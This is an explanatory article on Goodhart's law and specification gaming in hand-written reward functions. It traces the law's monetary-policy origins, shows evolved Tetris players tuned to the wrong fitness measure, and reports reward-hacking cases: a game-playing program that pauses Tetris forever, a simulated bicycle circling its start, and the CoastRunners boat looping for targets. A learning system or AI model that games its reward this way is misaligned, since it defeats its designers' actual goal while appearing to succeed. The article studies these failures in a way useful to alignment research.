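# Goodhart's law in hand-written reward functions

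## What does a hand-written reward measure, and what is it meant to measure?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of a machine's behaviour. A learning system then adjusts the behaviour to make the total as large as it can. People write these rules by hand for robots, game players and many other programs, and the rule usually leaves out some of what the writer had in mind. Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy, is the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it measured once people use it as a target. When a machine gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming.

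Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a house-cleaning robot. Its owners want the house clean and everything where it belongs. The designer needs something a camera can check, so they reward the robot for minimizing visible clutter. The robot can earn that reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under the tables.

The true objective is whatever the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here it is a clean house. The proxy is the measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective, in this case visible clutter. The optimiser is the training or search procedure that improves the proxy, and optimisation pressure is how strongly it does so. The optimiser in this example worked as intended, since it found behaviour with a high score, and the camera may have counted the clutter correctly too. The fault lies in the gap between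 an empty floor and a clean house, which existed before the robot moved. A less capable robot that could only lift things into the right box would have cleared the floor by tidying, and its designer might never have noticed the gap.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, make a similar distinction using the example of a robot that moves a mug. Their ideal specification is that the mug arrives within a certain time and that neither it nor anything else breaks. The design specification is the formula programmed into the robot, which might reward distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. Their sample formula has no term for damage to the mug itself, so a robot that avoids other objects and delivers a cracked mug to the right place on time loses no points.

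### How a score steers behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent tries something and receives a number, called the reward. The training procedure then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely, and repeats this over many attempts.

The standard vocabulary, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, set out in full, is small. A state is the situation at one moment: where the robot stands and where each object lies. An action is one of the things the agent can do there. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, possibly by giving each action a probability. Running a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the reward function R attaches a number to each step. The return of that run is

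G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The policy and the world may both involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The expected return is the average of these returns. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

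Suppose three socks lie on the floor, the robot earns 1 each time a sock leaves the camera's view, and γ is 0.9. A tidy robot takes one step to pick up a sock and another to put it in its drawer, so it earns 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and its return is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵, or about 2.22. A robot that kicks the socks under the sofa takes one step per sock, so it earns 1, 1, 1, and its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the third kick fails half the time and the robot then gives up, its return is either 2.71 or 1.90, and the expected return of about 2.31 is still higher than the tidy robot's.

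The tidy robot puts three socks in the drawer, and the kicking robot puts none there. Raising γ to 1 would not fix the reward, because both robots would then earn 3 (if no kick fails). Somebody chose the discount factor too, and its value in this example gives the kicking robot the higher score.

Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, runs each one, and gives it a single score for its whole performance. It then replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers and repeats the process. It never has to work out which action deserved the credit. In both methods, the designer also decides what the candidates can do and where they do it, but expresses the purpose only through the score.

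### Three places to write the number

The word "score" covers three different things that people write, and the differences matter when something goes wrong.

An evaluation function scores situations so that a program can choose the move that leads to the best score. For example, a simple chess program might add up the pieces on each side whenever it chooses a move. The program doesn't need to learn anything. A reward function is used during training, when the training procedure adds up the rewards and adjusts the policy to increase the total. The trained policy can run without the reward function, so correcting a bad reward function has no effect until someone retrains the policy. A fitness function scores each candidate in an evolutionary search, and the search uses the scores to decide which candidates to keep. It scores the candidate as a whole and doesn't need to be part of it.

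An evaluation function can also be wrong because it forecasts reward badly. Karwowski and colleagues define the value of a state as the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy, and a hand-written evaluation function is in effect a person's guess at that value. In chess, a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else may state the goal well enough, while a count of pieces forecasts the winner badly. A reward for visible tidiness misstates the goal itself, so even a perfect forecast of that reward would only help the robot hide the mess under the sofa sooner.

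One system can contain two of these formulas. In Tetris, the player packs falling pieces into a well, and complete rows disappear. A program can try every placement of the current piece and score each resulting board with an evaluation function, which combines a few measured properties called features. For example, the score might be minus four times the number of holes in the pile, minus the pile's height. A board with two holes and a height of 5 gets −13, and a board with one hole and a height of 8 gets −12, so the program builds the taller pile. The four is a guess, so the designer may prefer to let an evolutionary search choose the weights, with the number of rows cleared in test games as the fitness function.

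Either formula can fail without the other. The evaluation function may leave out something that matters, such as deep narrow shafts in the pile, and then the search may find no pair of weights that plays well. The fitness function may also be wrong even when the features are fine. Many versions of Tetris award far more points for clearing four rows at once than for clearing them one at a time. If the designer wants points, a plain count of rows is the wrong measure because it treats the two alike, and the search may keep cautious players that never set up a four-row clearance. Both failures produce weak play, so watching the program would not show which formula to fix.

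### Why people settle for a proxy

Sometimes an agent would achieve the true objective too rarely to learn from a reward for that alone. Suppose a task takes twenty correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and gives a reward only at the end. An agent that starts by choosing at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, and until it succeeds every attempt earns zero, so the training procedure can't tell which choices were better. Rudner and Toner say that machines struggle to learn even simple objectives that take many decisions to reach, and they count this among the main obstacles to a good specification. Designers therefore reward progress toward the goal. In another household example from Dharna and colleagues, the robot gets positive rewards for actions that bring a mug closer to the sink, and negative ones for failures such as breaking the mug.

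Other goals take too long to measure. An employer may need years to find out whether a recruit was a good choice, but it already has records of past hiring. Amazon trained a tool on the résumés of people it had hired, and the tool rated new applicants from one to five stars. As Rudner and Toner recount, engineers discovered after several months that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice. The ratings came from data rather than a hand-written formula, but people had still chosen resemblance to earlier recruits as the measure of merit.

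Some goals are hard to state formally. Anyone who lives in a house can tell when things are where they belong, but few could write that as an equation over camera images. The designer also has to write the rule before seeing the odd situations the machine will meet. Learned reward models, which fit the score to human judgements, are one response to this difficulty, though the learned score is also a proxy.

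Rudner and Toner point out that much of the progress in machine learning has come on tasks with good-enough proxies. For example, researchers who want a program to classify any image correctly train it to make few errors on a fixed set of labelled images, and that works well. Predicting the next word in a text turned out to be a powerful but imperfect proxy for giving a sensible response. Karwowski and colleagues think it is often better to treat a reward function as a proxy than as a definition of the task. It is hard to know how far one can optimize a proxy before the results stop matching the intended goal.

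### Where Goodhart's law comes from

The economist Charles Goodhart advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. Early on, the Bank asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people held. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the results, published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relationship for both narrow money and broad money, which includes deposits that earn interest. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone.

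The new regime arrived in 1971, and over the next two years broad money grew far faster than the relationship predicted. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. At one point some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and putting the money back into a bank deposit. Such deposits raised the broad-money figure without anyone having earned or spent more. The relationship for narrow money held up. Goodhart also noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that broke down most clearly was almost always the one for the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

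Goodhart turned that observation into a joke in a footnote. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference in Sydney in July 1975, identifies the paper as "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". In the most quoted wording, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By 1997 Goodhart had dropped "tend to" and was saying that a regularity "will collapse" when a government relies on it. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of a first-person account of the episode, describes the original as a throwaway line based on limited observation. It contrasts the line with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's worked-out argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

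Some later evidence did point the same way. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, also published by the Australian bank, describes 1985 work in which the economist Andersen compared measures of money across a range of developed economies. In each country, the measure that policy targeted behaved differently from the others. This supports the idea that people respond to a target, but a difference in behaviour is a much weaker result than the collapse Goodhart's law describes.

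The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. She wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. She was building on the accounting scholar Hoskin, whose *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) had already given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

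Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". In one of his examples, universities hope for good teaching but reward research. Kerr put part of the blame on managers' fondness for criteria they could count. People often cite the paper alongside Goodhart's law, but it describes a different failure. Goodhart's regularity held until the Bank of England tried to use it for control. In Kerr's cases, the reward may never have matched what people hoped for, and the error can show up without much optimisation pressure.

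Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then be sensible. This defence is hard to apply to a machine that learns only from its reward. A lecturer knows from colleagues, students and habit that teaching matters, whatever the promotion committee counts, but the sock-kicking robot can learn about drawers only from its reward.

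### What the law leaves open

The popular wordings of Goodhart's law make different claims. Goodhart's concerns a statistical relationship. Strathern's concerns how informative a measure is, and it can hold without any harm to the underlying goal. Students who all get the same degree, for example, may have learned as much as ever. Karwowski and colleagues call the law an informal principle and attach a more specific prediction to it, that pushing up the proxy improves performance on the true objective up to a critical point and then makes it worse. Neither older wording includes this rise and fall, and none of the three versions implies that every proxy does harm from the outset.

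British banks and borrowers changed their behaviour when the rules changed. Officials can add to the problem. *Goodhart's law* points out that those who set a target often have reason to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation when they see it. A robot's socks do not respond to incentives, but LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on a forum popular with AI alignment researchers, offers an explanation that does not depend on such a response. It says that a proxy describes the real goal only in part, and an optimiser pursues all of the proxy, including the part that nobody wanted. The entry also credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with dividing Goodhart's law into four kinds of failure.

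Goodhart's law does not specify how much optimization is too much, how quickly the link between a measure and its goal breaks down, or which measures will stay reliable. A designer therefore cannot use it to predict when, or whether, a particular reward function will fail during training.

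## What happened when Tetris evaluation functions were evolved?

Tetris is simple enough that a reader can check by hand how changing the evaluation function changes the play. Researchers have been tuning these functions since the 1990s. They are often short, with six or eight features, and nearly everyone who tuned one judged it by the number of rows, or lines, cleared before the game ends.

The standard Tetris board is ten columns wide and twenty rows tall. Pieces come in seven shapes of four cells each and arrive in random order, and the game ends when the pile leaves no room for the next one. Every game eventually ends, because some sequences of pieces defeat any player and one of them will turn up sooner or later. *Building Controllers for Tetris* (Thiery and Scherrer, 2009) puts the number of possible boards at about 5.6 × 10⁵⁹. A program can't store the best move for each of them,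 so it needs a formula that can score any board. Most research programs are given only the current piece, and they choose its column and orientation without time pressure before dropping it.

### How a program scores a placement

Algorta and Şimşek (2017), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, give 17 as the median number of possible placements for a piece. The program scores the board that each one would leave with a weighted sum,

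V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is a feature and each w is the weight on it. The program has no plan beyond the current move, so any foresight has to come from the choice of features and weights.

The best-known formula of this kind came from Pierre Dellacherie, who described himself as an average Tetris player. Dellacherie picked six features and set their weights by trial and error. Thiery and Scherrer recovered the formula from the program's source code:

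V = − landing height + eroded piece cells − row transitions − column transitions − 4 × holes − cumulative wells

Landing height is the height at which the piece comes to rest. The eroded piece cells feature is the number of rows the move clears multiplied by the number of the piece's own cells that vanish with them. A row transition is a pair of neighbouring cells in a row, one full and one empty, and a column transition is the same thing in a column. A hole is an empty cell with a full cell somewhere above it. A well is a run of empty cells in one column with full cells on both sides, and a well of depth d counts as 1 + 2 + … + d. This sum penalizes deep wells far more than shallow ones, because the player has to wait for a long bar to fill them.

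In this example, the board is five columns wide and six rows tall. The bottom row is full except for its rightmost cell, and the current piece is the straight four-cell bar. The program could stand the bar upright in the gap, which clears the bottom row and leaves three cells in the right-hand column. Or it could lay the bar flat on the four full cells, which clears nothing and leaves a shaft two rows deep on the right. In the table below, the walls and floor count as full, landing height is measured to the middle of the piece, and the last four features describe the board after any complete rows are cleared.

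| Feature | Dellacherie's weight | Upright in the gap | Flat on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing height | −1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Eroded piece cells | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row transitions | −1 | 12 | 12 |
| Column transitions | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Holes | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative wells | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | −18.5 | −22 |

The program places the bar upright and clears the row. Most of the difference in score comes from the well, which carries a penalty of 1 + 2 = 3. Sliding the flat bar one column to the right would be even worse, because it would cover the gap and make a hole.

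Someone playing for points might well choose the flat placement. After two more like it, the shaft on the right would be four rows deep, and the next long bar would earn the bonus for clearing four rows at once. Dellacherie's formula has no term for the chance of earning that bonus later.

### Letting a search choose the weights

In an evolutionary search for a Tetris player, each candidate is a list of weights, and its fitness is usually the number of lines it clears. Thiery and Scherrer describe an early case, the computer player in Xtris, a free version of Tetris. Its developer evolved 50 sets of six weights over 18 generations, which took 500 hours of machine time across 20 workstations. The resulting player cleared about 50,000 lines per game.

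The cross-entropy method is a close relative. Instead of altering individual candidates, it keeps a bell curve for each weight and moves the curves towards whatever worked. Szita and Lőrincz, who brought the method to Tetris in 2006, used it as follows:

1. Give every weight a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 100.
2. Draw 100 complete sets of weights from these curves.
3. Play one game with each set and count the lines.
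4. Keep the ten sets that cleared the most.
5. Centre each curve on the average of those ten sets, and set its variance to the variance among them plus a small extra amount, called noise.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the hole weights of the ten best players average −8, with a variance of 30. If the noise adds 4 to the variance, the next hundred hole weights come from a curve centred on −8 with a variance of 34. The noise keeps the curves from narrowing too early around weights that are only fairly good.

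Adding noise to the search makes a large difference. In *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, Thiery and Scherrer (2009) ran the search ten times for each kind of noise. Without noise, the final players cleared between 100 and 3,000 lines. With constant noise, they cleared between 100,000 and 200,000, and with noise that shrank over time, between 5,000 and 250,000. Szita and Lőrincz, whose best player came from the version with shrinking noise, had run each version only once because the runs took a month in total.

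Amine Boumaza used a third method, an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. It resembles the cross-entropy method but also tracks how the weights vary together, so it can learn, for example, that a heavier penalty on one feature works best with a lighter penalty on another. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which moves are chosen, so only their proportions matter. In *How to design good Tetris players*, Boumaza (2013) found that this made the search drift towards ever larger weights, and fixed it by rescaling every candidate's weight vector to the same length.

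None of these methods uses any knowledge of why holes are bad. The designer supplies the features, and the line count decides everything else.

### How many lines the players cleared

Dellacherie, an average Tetris player, set a program's weights by hand, and it averaged about 660,000 lines over 56 games. The early reinforcement learning programs, which were designed to estimate how many lines would follow from each position, averaged between about 30 and 6,800. Szita and Lőrincz reached about 350,000 with the cross-entropy method and a different set of 21 features, most of them column heights and differences between neighbouring columns. For several years, Dellacherie's program beat every program that tuned its own weights and was given only the current piece.

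Part of the explanation may be that precise weights often don't matter. A program needs only the signs of the weights to discard a placement that is worse than another on at least one feature and better on none. Algorta and Şimşek report that this rule alone cuts the median number of placements worth considering from 17 to 3.

Thiery and Scherrer then used the cross-entropy method to tune the weights on Dellacherie's features. On their simulator, the hand-set weights cleared 5.2 million lines on average and the tuned weights 17 million. Adding two features of their own, the number of rows with holes and how deep the holes were buried, raised the average to 35 million. Boumaza got similar results on the same simulator: 6.6 million lines for the hand-set weights, 16.6 million for evolved weights on the same six features, and 36.3 million with all eight.

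*On the evolution of artificial Tetris players* (Boumaza, 2009) reported that evolution rediscovered published strategies. Algorta and Şimşek describe the evolved weights as very close to Dellacherie's. A search guided only by line counts had arrived at roughly the preferences that a person had worked out by hand. The remaining differences still mattered, because the evolved weights cleared about two and a half times as many lines as Dellacherie's in the later comparison.

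These comparisons are valid because both players faced the same game, but comparing scores across studies can be very misleading. Dellacherie's 660,000 lines came from the original form of the game, in which each piece appears inside the board and needs room to move. Most researchers use a simplified form, where the player chooses the column before the piece enters, and there the same formula clears 5.2 million. That figure also depends on Thiery and Scherrer's program never considering a placement that ends the game when another is available, a detail they found in no earlier publication. Without this precaution, the average falls to 850,000. Removing one row from the top of the board cuts the average from 5.2 million to 2.5 million.

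The length of a Tetris game varies so much by chance that the standard deviation of the line count is about as large as its mean. The 95 per cent margin of error on an average of N games is therefore roughly 2/√N of that average, or about 27 per cent for Dellacherie's 56 games. Better players are harder to measure precisely because each of their games takes longer.

The highest score in this literature comes from *An Evolutionary Approach to Tetris* (Böhm, Kókai and Mandl, 2005), whose evolved player Algorta and Şimşek list at 480 million lines. That player could see the next piece as well as the current one, which makes the game much easier. Thiery and Scherrer also note that the study gave no averaged results for the standard board because the games took too long. The score is therefore not evidence that this search worked better than later ones.

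These searches succeeded by their own measure, the number of lines cleared. The clearest evidence comes from a board of five columns and five rows, small enough for Thiery and Scherrer to compute the best possible strategy exactly. That strategy clears just under 14 lines on average, and Boumaza's evolved player matched it to within the margin of error. Nobody knows the best possible average on the full board, but the tuned players cleared far more lines there than the hand-set one, by playing well rather than by exploiting a fault in the simulator.

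People still tune Tetris players in this way. *Heuristic Optimization of a Tetris Bot Using Genetic Algorithms* (Erkalkan, 2026) combined an evolutionary search with weights that change during play as the pile grows, and raised the average number of lines cleared from 56 to 91. The average score in those tests is exactly 100 times the average number of lines. When a game awards the same number of points for every line, clearing the most lines also gives the highest score, but most people play versions where the two goals differ.

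### The same features with four different goals

In *Tetris™*, Sibert, Gray and Lindstedt (2015) compared tuned programs with human players to learn how people play. They used the cross-entropy method with four fitness functions: points scored, lines cleared, highest level reached, and number of times four lines were cleared at once. They ran each one with Dellacherie's six features and again with a larger set of 48, which produced eight programs.

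The searches ran for 80 generations of 100 candidates, with one game per candidate. The researchers capped each game at 506 pieces because that was the length of the longest human game in their laboratory. After each generation, they averaged the best ten candidates and had the result play 30 test games. They recorded the points from those games even when the search had optimized a different measure.

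With the six features, the searches for lines and for points ended with these weights, scaled so that the largest is 1 in size:

| Feature | Tuned for lines | Tuned for points |
|---|---|---|
| Landing height | −0.45 | −0.29 |
| Eroded cells | +0.32 | −0.81 |
| Row transitions | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Column transitions | −0.64 | −1 |
| Holes | −1 | −0.61 |
| Wells | −0.13 | −0.05 |

Five of the six weights changed only in size, and the penalty on wells fell by more than half. The weight on eroded cells changed sign, so the formula tuned for points penalizes clearing cells of the current piece.

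These changes reverse the choice on the five-column board. With the weights tuned for lines, the upright bar scores about −7.1 and the flat bar −7.6, so the program clears the row, as Dellacherie's did. With the weights tuned for points, the upright bar scores about −10.6 and the flat bar −9.8, so the program lays the bar flat and leaves the shaft open.

Although the program is penalized for clearing rows, the other terms limit how long it can put this off. Sibert and colleagues define eroded cells simply as the number of the piece's cells that vanish, so dropping the bar into a shaft and clearing four rows lowers the score by 4 × 0.81 = 3.24. The penalties for a high landing and a deep well keep rising as the pile grows. Suppose the five-column board were taller and every piece were a long bar. A program with these weights would keep laying bars flat until the shaft was eight rows deep.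 At that point, the penalty for laying another bar flat would exceed the penalty for clearing four rows, so the program would drop the bar into the shaft. In a real game, only about one piece in seven is a bar, so the strategy is riskier than in this example.

In the test games, the programs tuned for lines or for level improved quickly and then stayed just under 100,000 points. Those tuned for points or for four-line clearances took longer to learn and varied more from game to game, but reached higher scores. The best human player averaged 174,000 points over their four highest games, and the next best averaged 93,000. The programs had an advantage over all the human players because they had no time limit on each move and could place pieces instantly.

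### Why counting lines stopped working

The limit on the number of pieces explains most of the result. Each piece has four cells, so 506 pieces contain 2,024 cells. Each line uses up ten, so no player can clear more than 202 lines. A player that survives all 506 pieces with a low pile gets close to 202 lines however it clears them. In later figures from the same laboratory, a player tuned to clear lines cleared 200 and scored 103,342 points, while one tuned to score points cleared only 168 lines and scored 175,455.

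Once most candidates in a generation survive to the end, their line counts differ by only a few. The search still keeps the top ten, but this now means choosing candidates with 200 lines over those with 199. Selecting this way does not favor candidates that clear four lines at a time, and it slightly penalizes them, because building a tall pile before a long bar arrives sometimes ends the game early.

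A player that reaches the ceiling of 202 lines can still raise its score by clearing more lines at once. In the usual Nintendo scoring, clearing one line earns 40 points and clearing four at once earns 1,200, and the game multiplies both by the current level plus one. If the level starts at 0 and rises after every ten lines, then 200 lines cleared one at a time earn 400 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 84,000 points. The players tuned for lines got stuck close to that score, and a few double clearances would account for the difference. The same 200 lines cleared four at a time would earn about 630,000 points. No player came near that, but it shows how widely scores can vary for the same line count.

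Sibert and colleagues write that clearing four lines at once earns 13.3 times as many points as clearing four lines separately, but the Nintendo values give 1,200 ÷ 160 = 7.5. Their paper has no table of points, but the study's participants played on Meta-T, the laboratory's own software, which uses the Nintendo values. *Less is More*, a later paper by Sibert, Speicher and Gray from the same laboratory, also gives the ratio as 7.5. The 13.3 is probably a mistake, though the argument holds with either number.

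The level rises with the number of lines cleared, so it is a poor substitute for points for the same reason as the line count. The number of four-line clearances is also a proxy, but it worked about as well as points did. Although it leaves out points from smaller clearances, in a game of this length it tracks the part of the score where good players differ.

The human games also suggest that points were the right target. The experimenters had told people to maximise their score. Sibert and colleagues checked how often each program would have put the piece where the human did, using 370,131 moves by 67 players. The programs tuned for points or four-line clearances matched the human moves better than those tuned for lines or level. They matched about 45 per cent of the weakest player's moves and about 65 per cent of the strongest players'. The researchers had expected them to predict novices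 better than experts, since the programs look only one piece ahead.

This doesn't make the earlier line-counting studies wrong, since they were designed to produce long games and did. The problem arises when someone expects a player from those studies to be good at the game people play, which has a points table and a limited number of pieces.

### Training on the wrong kind of game

Changing the fitness function from lines to points does not remove the problem if the training games are too long. In *The tortoise wins only when the race is long*, Sibert and Gray (2017) optimized players separately for long and short games. The best long-game player was slow and steady, while the best short-game player took larger risks for larger rewards. Players trained on long games did worse in short games than players trained on short ones.

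Without a limit on pieces, survival matters more than the bonus for clearing four lines at once. If we ignore levels, a cautious player who clears a million single lines earns 40 million points, while a bold player who clears 200 lines in fours and then loses earns 60,000. A search that selects for points will correctly keep the cautious player in that game. But if the game stops after 506 pieces, the bold player scores more. The fitness function is the same in both cases, so a designer who checked only the formula would find nothing wrong with it.

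Other shortcuts in training can have a similar effect. Good players' games last so long that a single search on the standard board may take weeks, so some researchers train on a smaller one. Boumaza trained a player on a board of six columns and twelve rows, and it cleared 17 million lines on the standard board, against 36.3 million for one trained at full size. Boumaza suspects that training on a small board makes a player too specialised for that size. Boumaza then kept the full board but made the two most awkward shapes more common, raising the chance of each from 1 in 7 to 3 in 11. The games became much shorter and training time fell from months to hours, yet the player still cleared 36.3 million lines in the ordinary game. Both shortcuts made games end sooner, and it isn't obvious in advance which would produce the better player.

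The weights a search finds also depend on which pieces the player can see during training. In *Less is More*, Sibert and colleagues trained one player to consider only the current piece and another to consider the next piece as well. They tuned both for points in games of up to 525 pieces. They expected the extra information to help, but the first player averaged about 204,000 points over ten test games and the second about 133,000. When they hid the next piece from the second player, its average fell to 220 points, and in several games it scored nothing. With only one player of each kind and ten games, this is weak evidence against looking ahead, and earlier work on line counts had found that seeing the next piece helps a great deal. But the drop to 220 points does show that weights can perform far worse when the conditions differ from those they were tuned in.

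### The program that paused the game

The most famous Tetris story in discussions of reward hacking is about a different program from these players. That program did pause the game, but nobody had told it to avoid losing. The instruction comes from the usual retelling, in which the AI pauses the game forever.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a general-purpose program for playing old Nintendo games. Murphy wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke research, but insists that the work is real. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, and games tend to store values such as the score or the player's position in fixed places. Murphy briefly recorded himself playing a game. His software then looked for memory values that rose during the recording, because he assumed that winning means some number goes up.

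One number is often not enough to measure progress. In Super Mario Bros., the level after World 1-4 is World 2-1, so the second number falls when the player advances. The software therefore compared lists of values in order, as a dictionary orders words, so a rise in the first value counted as progress whatever happened to the second. It built many such lists and gave more weight to those that rose most between the start and end of the recording. A second program then tried possible sequences of button presses and kept those that made the lists rise.

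This worked well for Super Mario Bros., where the program got through the first level every time, but it failed at Tetris. Some of the lists the program inferred for Tetris appear to be frame counters, which rise steadily whatever the player does, and others seem to have included the score. Murphy judged that the program placed its pieces worse than randomly, and it cleared no lines. He suggests this may be because the game gives a few points for placing a piece, which would reward the program for stacking pieces quickly instead of fitting them together. That would be a case of rewarding partial progress, but he did not test this explanation.

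Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused. It could pause because the start button, which also pauses the game, was among the inputs it had learned from the recording. The only general goal a person had written was that numbers in memory should go up, so the episode is little evidence of what happens when someone writes a reward for Tetris itself.

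The program had also paused when it was in trouble in another game, Bubble Bobble. Murphy thinks the paused game probably looked like modest progress because some values, such as the current position in the music, kept rising. The program never resumed Tetris, but in Bubble Bobble it waited about a thousand frames, found a promising sequence of moves and went on to kill three monsters.

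## Why can rewarding progress teach a machine to go in circles?

Murphy never tested whether points for placing a piece led his program to stack pieces carelessly, but researchers have documented the same kind of fault in other games and in a simulated bicycle. In each case, the machine earned rewards for steps that normally lead towards the goal, and it learned to repeat those steps without reaching it.

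Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps so that a distant goal is easier to learn. Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed the idea from behavioural psychology. In the earlier example of twenty choices with four options each, an agent that earned a point after every correct choice, and could try again after a wrong one, would need about 80 guesses on average instead of a trillion attempts.

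Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Designers often replace it with a dense reward, which gives feedback at many steps. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, winning is so rare that researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, but many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

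### The bicycle that circled its starting point

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. At each step, the program chose one of nine combinations of how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. The reward for balancing was −1 if the bicycle fell over and 0 otherwise (Randløv reused this rule in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*). The rule ignores direction, so a bicycle that circles forever scores as well as one that rides to the goal.

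To get the bicycle to its goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments, they did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and the reward function was rewarding it for doing so.

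Suppose the rule gives one point for every metre closer to a goal 1,000 metres away. A lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then 40 metres back, so it earns 40 points and makes no progress. After 25 laps, or about 3.1 kilometres of riding, the bicycle has earned the same 1,000 points as it would for the whole journey to the goal, and it can earn more by continuing to circle.

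Under this rule, riding straight still gives about three times as much reward per metre as circling, so a bicycle that could already steer well would collect reward faster by riding to the goal. Circling would come out ahead only after a long time. The circles may have had as much to do with the difficulty of the task as with the reward for circling, because the program had to learn to balance and steer at once. An agent that can't yet ride straight can still get some reward for riding in a curve. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get the bicycle to its goal.

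### When a loop is worth more than the goal

Whether a loop beats the goal depends on how much each one pays, how long each one takes and how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the goal takes 50 steps to reach, pays 100 and ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. The agent can instead follow a loop that pays x every 10 steps for ever. A reward that is t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value, so the two options are worth

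goal: 100γ⁵⁰

loop: xγ¹⁰ + xγ²⁰ + xγ³⁰ + … = xγ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

The loop wins when x is greater than 100γ⁴⁰(1 − γ¹⁰).

| Discount factor γ | Value of the goal | Value of the loop | Loop wins when x exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.54x | 0.96 |
| 0.98 | 36.4 | 4.47x | 8.2 |
| 0.99 | 60.5 | 9.46x | 6.4 |
| 0.999 | 95.1 | 99.5x | 0.96 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever beats reaching a goal worth 100 if each lap earns a reward of more than about 6.4. At 0.999, a lap reward above about 0.96 is enough. The higher discount factor gives more weight to future rewards, which raises the value of the goal by about half but the value of endless laps more than tenfold. If the discount factor is 1 and the episode has no time limit, the total from any positive lap reward eventually exceeds the reward for the goal.

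Very short-sighted agents are easily drawn into the loop too. At a discount factor γ of 0.9, the goal is so far away that it is worth only half a point at the start, and looping again gives a higher return than heading for the goal once x exceeds about 0.96. This threshold is highest when γ is about 0.98. A designer who sees a short-sighted agent ignoring the goal may raise γ to make the goal matter more, but raising it past about 0.98 also makes the loop more attractive.

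A time limit keeps the loop's total reward finite but doesn't remove the incentive to circle. Suppose each episode lasts at most 200 steps, γ is 1, and every lap brings the agent back to the start. The best plan is then to circle for 150 steps and spend the last 50 reaching the goal. This earns 15x + 100, which is more than the agent would earn by going straight to the goal if x is positive. An observer who checked only whether the agent reached the goal would see it succeed in every episode.

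### Targets and shields that come back

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players earn points by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for their progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the game's score. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal set of tests for racing.

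The boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20 per cent higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally, although any human who finished the course did better at the race.

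The fault depended on the map as much as on the scoring rule. If the targets had stayed down once hit, the boat would have had to move along the course to find more. Dharna and colleagues think it probably would not have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had no lagoon. A designer who read only the scoring rule could easily have missed the problem, because giving points for targets along a route looks like a sensible way to get a boat to follow it.

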